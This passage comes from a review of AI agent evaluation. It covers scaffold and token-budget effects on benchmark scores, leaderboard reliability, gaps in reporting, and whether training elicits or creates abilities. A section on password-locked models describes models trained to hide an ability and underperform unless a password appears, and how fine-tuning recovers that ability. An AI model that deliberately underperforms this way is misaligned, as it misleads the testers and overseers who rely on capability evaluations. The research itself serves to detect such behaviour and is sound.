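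Bulut's results fall between the two positions. Leaving out the pair effects makes the fit significantly worse on both benchmarks, so abilities don't simply add. But the pair effects are small, with a standard deviation of 0.54 logits on SWE-bench Verified and 0.31 on Terminal-Bench, and they too partly reflect version changes and chance.

The studies seem to disagree mostly because they make different comparisons. Suppose a strong model scores 60 in one scaffold and 50 in another, while a weak model scores 20 and 30. The better scaffold depends on the model, as Liu and colleagues found, but the strong model leads in both. In Bulut's crossed SWE-bench runs, the order of two models changed between scaffolds in only 2 of 15 comparisons, both with small gaps. Adding separate model and scaffold effects therefore works well for ranking models of very different strength, but poorly for choosing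 a scaffold or ranking models that are close together.

It also predicts untried pairs of model and scaffold fairly well. When Bulut's data included a run's model and scaffold separately but not together, the predicted SWE-bench score was off by 7.4 percentage points on average. On Terminal-Bench, the error was 4.1 points when both had appeared in other runs. Most of this accuracy comes from knowing the model, since averaging the same model's other runs gave errors of 7.2 points on SWE-bench and 4.9 on Terminal-Bench. If the data included only the model or only the scaffold, the error rose to about 11 points on both benchmarks.

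Average errors can hide large misses, such as the one an additive rule would have made on CORE-Bench. Moving from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised the scores of three other Claude models by only 7.4 points on average. Adding that to Opus 4.5's 42% in CORE-Agent predicts about 50% in Claude Code, but it scored 78%. Ge and colleagues warn that their additive rule may stop working as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds, and Kapoor, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, suggested such tuning as one explanation for this jump. If that is right, predictions will be least reliable for a developer's newest models in its own scaffold.

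A rough test of a model-scaffold pair is cheap. Bulut simulated a test that picks each new task to match the agent's estimated ability so far. After 25 tasks, its estimate of the full SWE-bench Verified score was off by 3.2 points on average. Ge and colleagues put the cost of an average full run at $350 to $500, so a 25-task test might cost about $20. Such a test isn't precise enough to separate two good scaffolds, but it would usually detect a mismatch as large as the one on CORE-Bench. The method requires a benchmark whose task difficulties are already known.

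### What a score is reliable for

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) study how much a leaderboard's ranking would change if someone repeated the tests under different conditions. They analysed about 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and a smaller set from a second collection of benchmarks. Their measure, reliability, runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the differences a tester wants to measure.

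The reliability of a ranking depends on whether it compares complete systems or models. A good match between model and scaffold counts as signal for someone choosing a complete system, but as noise for someone ranking the models themselves, because the advantage would disappear in another scaffold. Across nine benchmarks, the reliability of rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed systems but only 0.15 to 0.84 for models.

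For models, the formula is

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/n_T + V_MS/n_S + V_R/(n_T × n_S))

V_M is the variance between models, V_MT the variance from some models suiting some tasks, V_MS the variance of the pair effects, and V_R the remaining randomness. The tester uses n_T tasks and n_S scaffolds. As the number of tasks grows, the second and fourth terms at the bottom shrink towards zero, but the pair effects don't. Reliability can therefore never exceed

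V_M / (V_M + V_MS/n_S)

unless the tester adds scaffolds. To take an invented case, let V_M and V_MT both be 1, V_MS be 0.5 and V_R be 3.3.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Attempts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.80 |
| 50 | 8 | 400 | 0.92 |

Ten times as many tasks barely help, while four times as many scaffolds remove most of the remaining noise.

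The real leaderboards show much the same pattern. Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Claude models and OpenAI's models did better in different scaffolds on that benchmark, so the ranking depends heavily on which scaffold the tester picks.

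However, each of the nine benchmarks has only two or three scaffolds, which is very little evidence about scaffolds in general. Hardy and colleagues also estimate how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds would agree. For Online Mind2Web the estimate is 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58, so the agreement is probably poor, but its exact level is still uncertain.

A capability threshold concerns the level a model reaches, not its rank, and Hardy and colleagues find that scores are much less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. If a weak scaffold lowers every model's score by 15 points, the ranking stays the same, but a dangerous model may fall below the threshold.

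A model can also get the same score with two scaffolds while solving different tasks with each. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. In Liu and colleagues' data, where systems differ in both model and scaffold, the best entry on SWE-bench Verified failed 104 of the 500 tasks, but 53 of those were solved by at least one of the other nine entries in the top ten. Liu and colleagues regard this as a small gain, which is reasonable for someone choosing a coding tool but not for a tester who wants to know which tasks are out of reach. Some of the 53 may have been lucky passes, though.

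Spreading the tests over many benchmarks is another way to improve model rankings. Hardy and colleagues project that using nine benchmarks instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their combined ranking also agreed better with four outside benchmarks than a simple average of scores did, although three of those comparisons covered only six or seven models. Using more benchmarks is more helpful for comparing models on agent tasks in general than for testing whether a model has reached a threshold for one dangerous ability, because success at booking flights is weak evidence of skill at hacking.

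### Why the variance shares conflict

Opus 4.5's score moved by 44 points on CORE-Bench Hard, yet the order of the models is more consistent across scaffolds on this benchmark than on any of the other eight. Hardy and colleagues estimate the agreement at 0.85. Their data for this benchmark cover 34 models, counting different reasoning settings as different models, and scores on the leaderboard run from 4% to 78%. With so many models spread so far apart, a few large changes near the top hardly change the overall order.

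The same effect explains most of the conflict between the leaderboard studies and the experiments. A variance share depends on which models the researchers included, because its denominator includes the variance between models. The table below holds the scaffold and pair variances from Bulut's crossed SWE-bench runs fixed and changes only the variance between models.

| Standard deviation between models, in logits | Model share | Scaffold share | Pair share |
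|---|---|---|---|
| 2.26 (Bulut's crossed runs) | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| 1.29 (Bulut's estimate for all runs) | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| 0.50 | 18% | 60% | 22% |
| 0.20 | 3% | 71% | 26% |

The scaffolds are equally helpful in every row, but they seem minor in the first and decisive in the last. Zhang and colleagues' experiment had a ratio of 7.8 and resembles the last two rows because its three models were nearly equal in strength.

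This also casts some doubt on the usual reading of Bulut's two SWE-bench results. The scaffold's share falls from 38% on all runs to 14% on the crossed runs, and Bulut attributes the higher figure to the missing comparisons. But the scaffold variance falls only from 1.19 to 0.85, while the total variance in ability about doubles, from 3.1 to 6.3. Missing comparisons can't easily explain that increase. The ten models that happened to have run in several scaffolds seem to differ more in strength than the rest, so much of the drop in the scaffold's share probably comes from the choice of models.

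The range of scaffolds similarly affects the scaffold variance. SWE-bench Verified's runs go back to October 2023 and include some very simple early designs. The Terminal-Bench runs date from October 2025 to May 2026, when developers had learned what works, and their scaffold variance is only 0.22.

Leaderboards probably also contain too few poorly matched models and scaffolds, because teams choose and tune the two together and submit results voluntarily. A team whose scaffold suits a model badly has little reason to publish the score. An experiment that runs every model in every scaffold includes those cases.

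The shares become meaningless when a benchmark is too easy, because neither a better model nor a better scaffold can do much to raise a score that is already near the maximum. On a leaderboard that Vals AI updated in September 2026, the top three models on SWE-bench Verified scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, all in mini-SWE-agent. The best run in Bulut's data had scored 79.2%.

For a safety decision, the size of the scaffold's effect is more useful than its share. If a model solves a task 20% of the time in an average scaffold, Bulut's estimates imply that a model-scaffold pairing one standard deviation better than average would raise that to about 31% on Terminal-Bench and 42% on the crossed SWE-bench runs. Both figures are slightly too high because the pair effects include some run-to-run noise. They also describe coding tasks, and no comparable estimate exists for tests of dangerous abilities.

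### Published claims without their test conditions

Readers can account for a scaffold's effect only if they know which scaffold was used. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined how often academic papers report this kind of information. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a research index for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and kept 18,574 that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning.

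Only 18.4% of the papers examined in full text report when the tests took place. Among papers on reasoning models, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts report whether reasoning was on or off. About 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. A doctor might read that AI fails at diagnosis when the study had tested one small model without tools, web search or reasoning.

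The models were often behind the best available ones even at the time of testing. Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median was 10.45 points, somewhat more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But they had to estimate the test date for most papers. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model listed on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points. Researchers who record the date may also choose newer models, so the true median for the whole literature could be anywhere between the two figures.

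Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat the tests, so they don't claim that better models or scaffolds would have reversed any particular result. In their illustration, weak choices on several settings together leave only 12% of the best system's performance. This figure deserves little weight because they multiplied the separate losses as if they were independent, and took the loss for a weaker scaffold from a comparison that also switches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They acknowledge both problems. Leaderboards are hard to interpret for the second reason, since their entries also differ in both model and scaffold.

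They propose a 13-item checklist for authors, covering details such as the model version, reasoning setting, tools and scaffold. Liu and colleagues ask leaderboards for a similar but machine-readable record of the model, scaffold, version and number of attempts. Without such a record, they had to exclude 54% of SWE-bench Verified submissions from their comparison of models and scaffolds.

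## Tests that vary how much computing an agent may use

The token budget is one of the test conditions that published results most often leave out. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that describe tests on the benchmarks in their study, and 42 gave no token limit. Readers of those 42 can't tell which failures happened only because the agent had too few tokens.

A tester can measure a capability curve, which shows performance at every budget up to some maximum. In the notation B(M, H, T), the tester fixes the model M and the scaffold H and varies the budget T. Suppose an agent attempts a task five times with up to 50 million tokens each time. Three runs succeed, after 400,000, 3 million and 20 million tokens, and the other two fail. The agent's success rate is 20% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million.

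### Six models, one simple scaffold

McFadyen and colleagues measured such curves for three Claude models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Besides Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro, they used three benchmarks that don't test software work. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions from many fields. HealthBench contains medical conversations, which a second model marks against criteria written by doctors. Each model attempted each task ten times, for a total of about 24,000 runs.

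They also reused two sets of hacking results from the AI Security Institute (AISI). One covers ten models on 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to break into a target system and find a hidden piece of text. The other covers five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

Every run in the main experiment used a ReAct loop. The scaffold began summarising older text once a conversation passed 130,000 tokens. Models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and after each one a message prompted them to refine it or try something different. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether its answer was correct, and a correct answer ended the run. In the other half, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. The scaffold stopped a run early if a second model classified the last three or more answers as equivalent.

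A run counted as a success once the model gave a correct answer, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. This scoring rule is generous to the runs without feedback, because a real user would have to decide which answer to keep. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

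### Where scores keep rising

The table compares the score at each benchmark's usual budget with the score at the largest budget tested, averaged over the six models. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale. Where the usual budget is a range, the table uses the top of the range. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
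|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on Terminal-Bench were rising almost as fast as those on FrontierMath, and the gain seems small only because the largest budget was 37% above the top of the usual range. The top of that range, 7.3 million tokens, is also unusually high. Terminal-Bench limits tasks by time, and a model uses roughly that many tokens in 3.3 hours, which is the longest limit for any task, while the median limit is 15 minutes.

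This explains an apparent conflict with AISI's summary of the same research. *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks. AISI doesn't say whether that figure is relative or in percentage points, but either way most of the gain came before 7.3 million tokens.

The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the test had only 12 problems and the gains differed greatly between models. Solving one more problem in every run would raise a score by 8.3 points.

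McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as levelled off if it is rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens at the largest budget, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. All six HealthBench curves levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. All six on Terminal-Bench were still rising at 10 million, and all ten on the capture-the-flag challenges were still rising at 50 million. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.5 was still improving only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it. That difference is probably due to chance, because each curve rests on 500 runs, so two extra successes in the last doubling are enough to count as a rise.

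In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI study with the security company Irregular, agents solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Each gain therefore took twice as many additional tokens as the one before, though the curve looks steady on a chart that gives equal space to each doubling.

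No model completed the 32-step simulated network attack The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so tests with smaller budgets would have shown no complete attacks. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average and was still improving at 100 million tokens. A later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and its progress levelled off near the top of the scale as the budget grew. Claude Sonnet 4.5's progress also levelled off, but after far fewer steps. The simulated network has no defenders and the agent isn't penalised for setting off alarms, so these results apply to poorly protected systems.

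### Why checkable work gains most

More tokens help an agent that can check its work so far, as agents can on Terminal-Bench and in most hacking tasks. On HealthBench the model has no tools and no patient, so it can reread its advice but can't test it.

The two feedback conditions give some direct evidence for this explanation. On Humanity's Last Exam, which also provides no tools, answers after the first raised the success rate by 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was correct, and by only 9.3 points when they weren't. On Terminal-Bench, where agents can already get a good deal of feedback from running their own programs, the gains were 12.4 and 8.4 points, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

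SWE-bench Pro fits this pattern less well. Its tasks also come with code to run, but scores barely rose when agents had more than the usual budget. Most failed runs ended because the model kept submitting nearly the same fix. Perhaps the agent's own checks had passed, and it couldn't tell that the benchmark's hidden tests would fail. Feedback on correctness made a small but significant difference, as one would expect if this explanation is right.

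Whether a tester should provide such feedback depends on whose use of the model the test is meant to represent. A criminal trying to break into a server learns whether an attempt worked, which is the same feedback the scaffold provided. A person asking a hard chemistry question usually doesn't know the answer, so nobody tells the model to try again when it is wrong. That person would not get the 25-point gain, and even part of the 9-point gain depends on picking the one correct answer from several.

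An agent can also divide its token budget among several shorter runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run using the whole budget with ten runs using a tenth of it each, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 66% to 72% on Terminal-Bench. It added about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro. Newer models gained less, and the two newest from OpenAI and the newest Claude did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

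Splitting raised scores most on HealthBench, from 50% to 78%, although longer runs had added almost nothing. Marking errors probably account for some of this gain. The marking model's scores often differed from those of two stronger models, by about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel, since the marks were too high about as often as too low. They would cancel in an average, but the best of ten unreliable marks is usually too high, so ten runs would seem to beat one even if the answers were no better.

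### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI compared the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve a task with the time the task would take a skilled human. The data covered 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks. The two quantities follow a power law:

tokens needed = a × (human time)^b

Here a is a constant, and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes twice as long needs twice as many tokens if b is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if b is 0.7.

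The Last Ones gives a rough value for a. Thirty million tokens for 20 hours of expert work is 25,000 tokens per minute. At that rate, with b equal to 1, a ten-minute task needs 250,000 tokens, a one-hour task needs 1.5 million and an eight-hour task needs 12 million. A cap of 2.5 million tokens allows the first two but makes the third impossible, however good the model is. A fixed cap therefore rules out the longest tasks first, which are mostly the hardest in the benchmark.

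*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, looked at tasks one at a time and found that a model tends to need a similar number of tokens each time it solves a particular task. Each task's curve is therefore close to a step, and averaging many tasks with steps in different places gives a gentle slope, which explains why the overall curves can rise so smoothly. The finding also suggests that long runs aren't merely a series of lucky guesses. If an agent had the same small chance of success at every moment, some of its successes on a given task would come very early and others very late.

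The relation between task length and tokens is much too loose to predict how many tokens a single task will need. *More compute, more capability* illustrates it with thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's, but those round figures rise faster than an exponent of 1.0 implies. Longer tasks also have fewer successful runs, so the lowest token count recorded for a success is less likely to be close to the true minimum. This may make the relation look steeper than it is.

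Within a narrow range of difficulty, experts' estimates of how long a task would take a person are a poor predictor of how many tokens an agent will use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared the two on 500 SWE-bench tasks. On about 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour, agents used fewer tokens than on the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

The minimum can also fall as models improve. AISI's hacking suite includes six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. That is at most about 5,200 tokens per minute of expert time, a fifth of the rate on The Last Ones.

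### Two hours or fourteen

AISI summarises its hacking results as a time horizon, at a success rate of 80% instead of METR's 50%. For years it capped these tests at 2.5 million tokens per task to compare old and new models. With this cap, the horizon of the best models doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. AISI knew that the cap lowered scores, but without it recent models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

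It then estimated horizons at several budgets. At the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend over the previous year's models also became about 60% steeper. For example, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would double about every 2.9 months if the trend were 60% steeper.

The trend line became steeper because newer models gained more from the larger budget. If the budget had multiplied every model's horizon by seven, the line would have moved up but kept its slope.

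The two horizons are rough. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is beyond the range AISI tested. AISI had experts' actual times for only a little over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. The 2-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect score on the six longest tasks at the same budget. That figure may be a point on the fitted trend line, which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded.

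Testers usually draw such curves by cutting off long runs at smaller budgets, but METR (2026) notes that this is equivalent to a separate test with a small budget only if the agent behaves the same way in both. An agent that expects only 2.5 million tokens might skip some checks and submit sooner than one that expects 50 million. AISI's estimates use this method, so they may understate what the models could do with 2.5 million tokens and exaggerate the gain from 50 million. METR doesn't know how large this effect is.

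None of this is likely to reverse the result, because the gain also appears well within the range of task lengths. For example, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours with the same change in budget.

That sixfold gain also shows that the budget wasn't the only obstacle. The new budget was 20 times the old one, so if longer tasks had failed only for lack of tokens, the horizon should have grown at least 20-fold under the power law, to about 13 hours. The model fell well short of that, so it seems to have lacked something other than tokens on many of the longer tasks.

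Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons an agent may use more tokens. The agent may be doing a bigger job, just as a person doing a bigger job works more hours, or it may be using more tokens for each hour of human work that the job represents. Redwood Research suspects that the first is normal up to some length of task, after which each model needs more and more tokens for a small improvement. AISI's frontier figures contain some of both. The horizon grew sevenfold, and the budget per minute of expert time nearly tripled, from about 21,000 tokens to about 60,000.

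### How much of the curve belongs to the model

Every model in these comparisons had the same scaffold and the same budget, but their curves still differed. Scores therefore depend on the model too, although a supporter of the system view could take their dependence on budget as further evidence that capability doesn't belong to the model. On the capture-the-flag challenges, the newer of any two models nearly always gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. On Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of the 15 possible pairs. With only six models this could be chance, but it is consistent with the capture-the-flag results.

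On the other three benchmarks, newer models didn't have clearly steeper curves. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. He plotted published scores against the tokens used, mostly on question-and-answer tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, and grouped the models by release date. In every group, scores eventually stopped rising. Newer models could generally use more tokens before their scores levelled off, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend. The method is crude because it compares different models at different settings instead of measuring one model as it uses more tokens. Still, the studies agree that the advantage of newer models is clearest on long tasks with tools.

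McFadyen and colleagues also separated three ways in which a newer model can be better:

- Reach is the share of tasks that it solves in at least two runs.
- Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach.
- Efficiency is how few tokens it needs for them.

Reach on tasks of average difficulty grew from the oldest model to the newest by about 63 points on FrontierMath, 49 on the capture-the-flag challenges and 25 on Terminal-Bench, but by less than 4 on SWE-bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the capture-the-flag challenges, but efficiency did not change significantly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

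Newer models are more efficient and also get further, so an older model often wouldn't catch up even with more tokens, at least within the budgets tested. One number could describe the progress only if each generation's curve were the previous one moved to the left. The whole curve, including the level at which it flattens, describes a model better. But each curve was measured with one plain scaffold, and a different scaffold could move the curve or change its shape.

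### Out of tokens or out of ability

In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent had to build simulations of electrical circuits with a budget of 115,000 output tokens. It passed only 1 of 48 runs because it kept using up its tokens before it had written anything. With twice the budget, it passed 32 of 62. A tester who tried only the smaller budget would have concluded that the model couldn't do the work.

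You can't tell from a score alone whether an agent failed by giving wrong answers or by running out of tokens. Suppose two models each solve 40 tasks out of 100. The first gives wrong answers to the other 60, while the second gives 5 wrong answers and runs out of tokens on 55. Only the second is likely to improve much with a larger budget.

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, turn this distinction into a statistical method. They borrow it from medical studies, in which some patients are still alive when the study ends and nobody knows how long they will live. An unfinished answer is similar, because its eventual length and correctness are unknown. One small model attempted the same number theory problem several times. It once gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens and once a wrong answer after 3,032, and in a third attempt it was still testing possible factors when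 it reached the limit of 4,096. The method uses all three kinds of outcome to estimate, for any budget up to the limit,

P(correct) = P(finished) × P(correct, if finished).

If the first factor is low, the model needs more tokens. If the second is low, more tokens are unlikely to help unless the model can use them to check its work. Jiang and colleagues applied the method to single answers to mathematics questions, and an agent that can revise its answer many times would need a more complicated version. The method also makes no predictions beyond the limit, where a safety tester would most want them.

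McFadyen and colleagues recorded how each run ended, which gives a simpler version of the same check. Among the runs that never found a correct answer despite feedback, 39% ran out of tokens on Terminal-Bench, 14% on FrontierMath, 8% on Humanity's Last Exam and 1% on SWE-bench Pro. Nearly all the others ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers. So even on Terminal-Bench, most of these failures weren't simply due to a lack of tokens.

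Repetition doesn't prove inability, though, since a different prompt or a fresh start might have gotten the model unstuck. A flat curve doesn't prove it either. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished the attack on Cooling Tower, AISI's second simulated network, which is built around industrial control equipment. But the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so the result was almost no evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The later version finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

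The most direct check is to raise the budget until the score stops rising. METR considers a single score good enough when scores level off at a fairly low budget, as they do on HealthBench. A large budget isn't very expensive for a single run. In AISI's study with Irregular, runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which many attackers could afford. Testers pay much more in total because they must run many tasks several times each.

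Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell one generation of models from the next. The full test used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens allowed per run. But they also found that the tasks a new model would solve for the first time were hard to predict, either from older models or from limited data. Short runs can therefore rank models with much less computing, but a tester who needs to know whether a model can carry out a particular long attack still has to do the long runs.

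## Whether further training adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Unlike a better scaffold or a larger token budget, further training changes the model's weights, so a higher score afterwards may reflect either a new ability or one the model already had that training brought out. METR found that OpenAI's post-training improved GPT-4 far more than METR's own scaffold work did, but couldn't tell from the scores which had happened.

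Whether further training adds abilities or brings out existing ones affects what an outsider could do with a copy of the weights. The outsider may need only a few examples and very little money to bring out a hidden ability, but would need suitable training data and perhaps a great deal of computing to create a new one.

### How little training is enough

To tell whether training added an ability or brought out an existing one, researchers usually measure how little training produces the ability and check whether the training examples could have taught it. Suppose a model fails to translate French until someone trains it on ten sentence pairs, and then it translates whole newspapers. Ten pairs contain too few words to teach the language, so the model must have learned French earlier. If it had needed ten million pairs, it could have learned French from them.

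A model also learns facts faster when it already partly knows them. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained a model on the code numbers that a medical reference list gives to signs of disease. Nobody can work out a code from the sign's name, so the model has to learn any code it doesn't know from the training examples. The best predictor of how quickly it learned a code was whether it already had some trace of that code that didn't reliably appear in its answers.

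Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, estimate how little information it takes to adapt a model to a task. They look for the shortest program that reaches a chosen score when given access to the model's weights, counting any training data, weight changes or prompts as part of the program. Nobody can compute the true minimum, but every program they find sets an upper limit on it. Programs of only 151 kilobytes were enough to adapt models to some of their tasks, which covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, brought a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on a set of school word problems by training just 13 numbers. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, the same as 26 letters of text, which is too little to hold even one arithmetic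 lesson.

A short program can still be hard to find, though, just as the combination of a safe is short but hard to guess. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. They found that base models often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, while post-trained models reached the same scores with far shorter ones. The base models could be made to do the tasks, but post-training had made this much easier. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues that the usual measures, such as accuracy and the number of examples, don't cleanly separate the two explanations either, and proposes measuring how much predictive information a model absorbs from its training data.

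### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers can test elicitation methods on a model in which they have deliberately hidden an ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, took models that were good at a task and trained them to do it well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the models without the password, and compared the resulting scores with those achieved using the password.

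When the task was to write a program or a mathematical solution, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one subject also recovered hidden performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. But on a fourth task, explaining the fault in a piece of code, models trained on reference answers never reached the score they got with the password.

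The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their hidden level, however many examples they got. A tester who suspects that a model is better than any available expert may likewise have only examples that are worse than what the model can do.

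Reinforcement learning, or training with rewards, requires a way to score answers but no example answers. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model produce 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and fault-finding. It worked less well in mathematics because the locked model was imitating a model that almost never solved a problem, so it produced few correct answers to reward.

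Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to make their models resist clever prompts, and they consider those models a poor test of prompting. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested prompting directly in *The Elicitation Game*. They used ordinary password-locked models and a more resistant kind, trained to disrupt its own internal processing whenever the password was missing. Prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but on programming tasks only fine-tuning recovered it from the resistant kind.

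A planted ability may be easier to recover than a natural one for several reasons. The lock can be a single simple rule about the password. Greenblatt and colleagues trained most of their strong models specifically for the task, so the hidden skill was fully formed, while a natural ability may exist only in pieces. The locked models also still attempted the task, if badly, so reinforcement learning had some attempts to reward.

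Some of the locks were also fragile. On two of the four tasks, even training on the weak model's own answers raised the score slightly. To see how much this mattered, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models on an artificial task with the lock present from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models locked afterwards, which is still a small number. The experiments show that fine-tuning can uncover an ability that training has recently hidden, but they provide much less evidence about whether it would find an ability that nobody knows is there.

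### Reinforcement learning and many attempts

Researchers have long disagreed about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities in ordinary models. To train a model to reason, a developer gives it problems with checkable answers, lets it try each one several times and adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Scores rise a lot, but if the base model already solved the same problems occasionally, the training may only have made it more reliable.

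Researchers test whether further training adds abilities or brings out existing ones by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts. Reinforcement learning then raises the success rate to 60% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second.

| | One attempt (pass@1) | 256 attempts (pass@256) |
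|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 99% |
| Trained model | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the base model can solve more problems if it may keep trying. In practice, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 correct answers out of 10, for example, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

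Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossing in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The table shows results for one of the models they tested, Qwen2.5-7B, on 821 competition problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
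| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms. At 256 attempts, models trained with three of them scored slightly higher than the base model on these problems, by at most 0.6 points. But none of the six clearly widened the range of problems the model could solve.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, a base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Lucky guesses are a concern because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the researchers allowed up to 1,024 attempts. That many random guesses would hit a given answer 64% of the time. They therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved,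 and found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. Programming tests are much harder to pass by guessing, and they showed a similar pattern. In one range of problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised the score at every number of attempts, which suggests that the model learned something new. This fits the usual test for a new ability, since the solutions contained reasoning that the base model didn't produce by itself.

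### Why rewards mostly strengthen what is there

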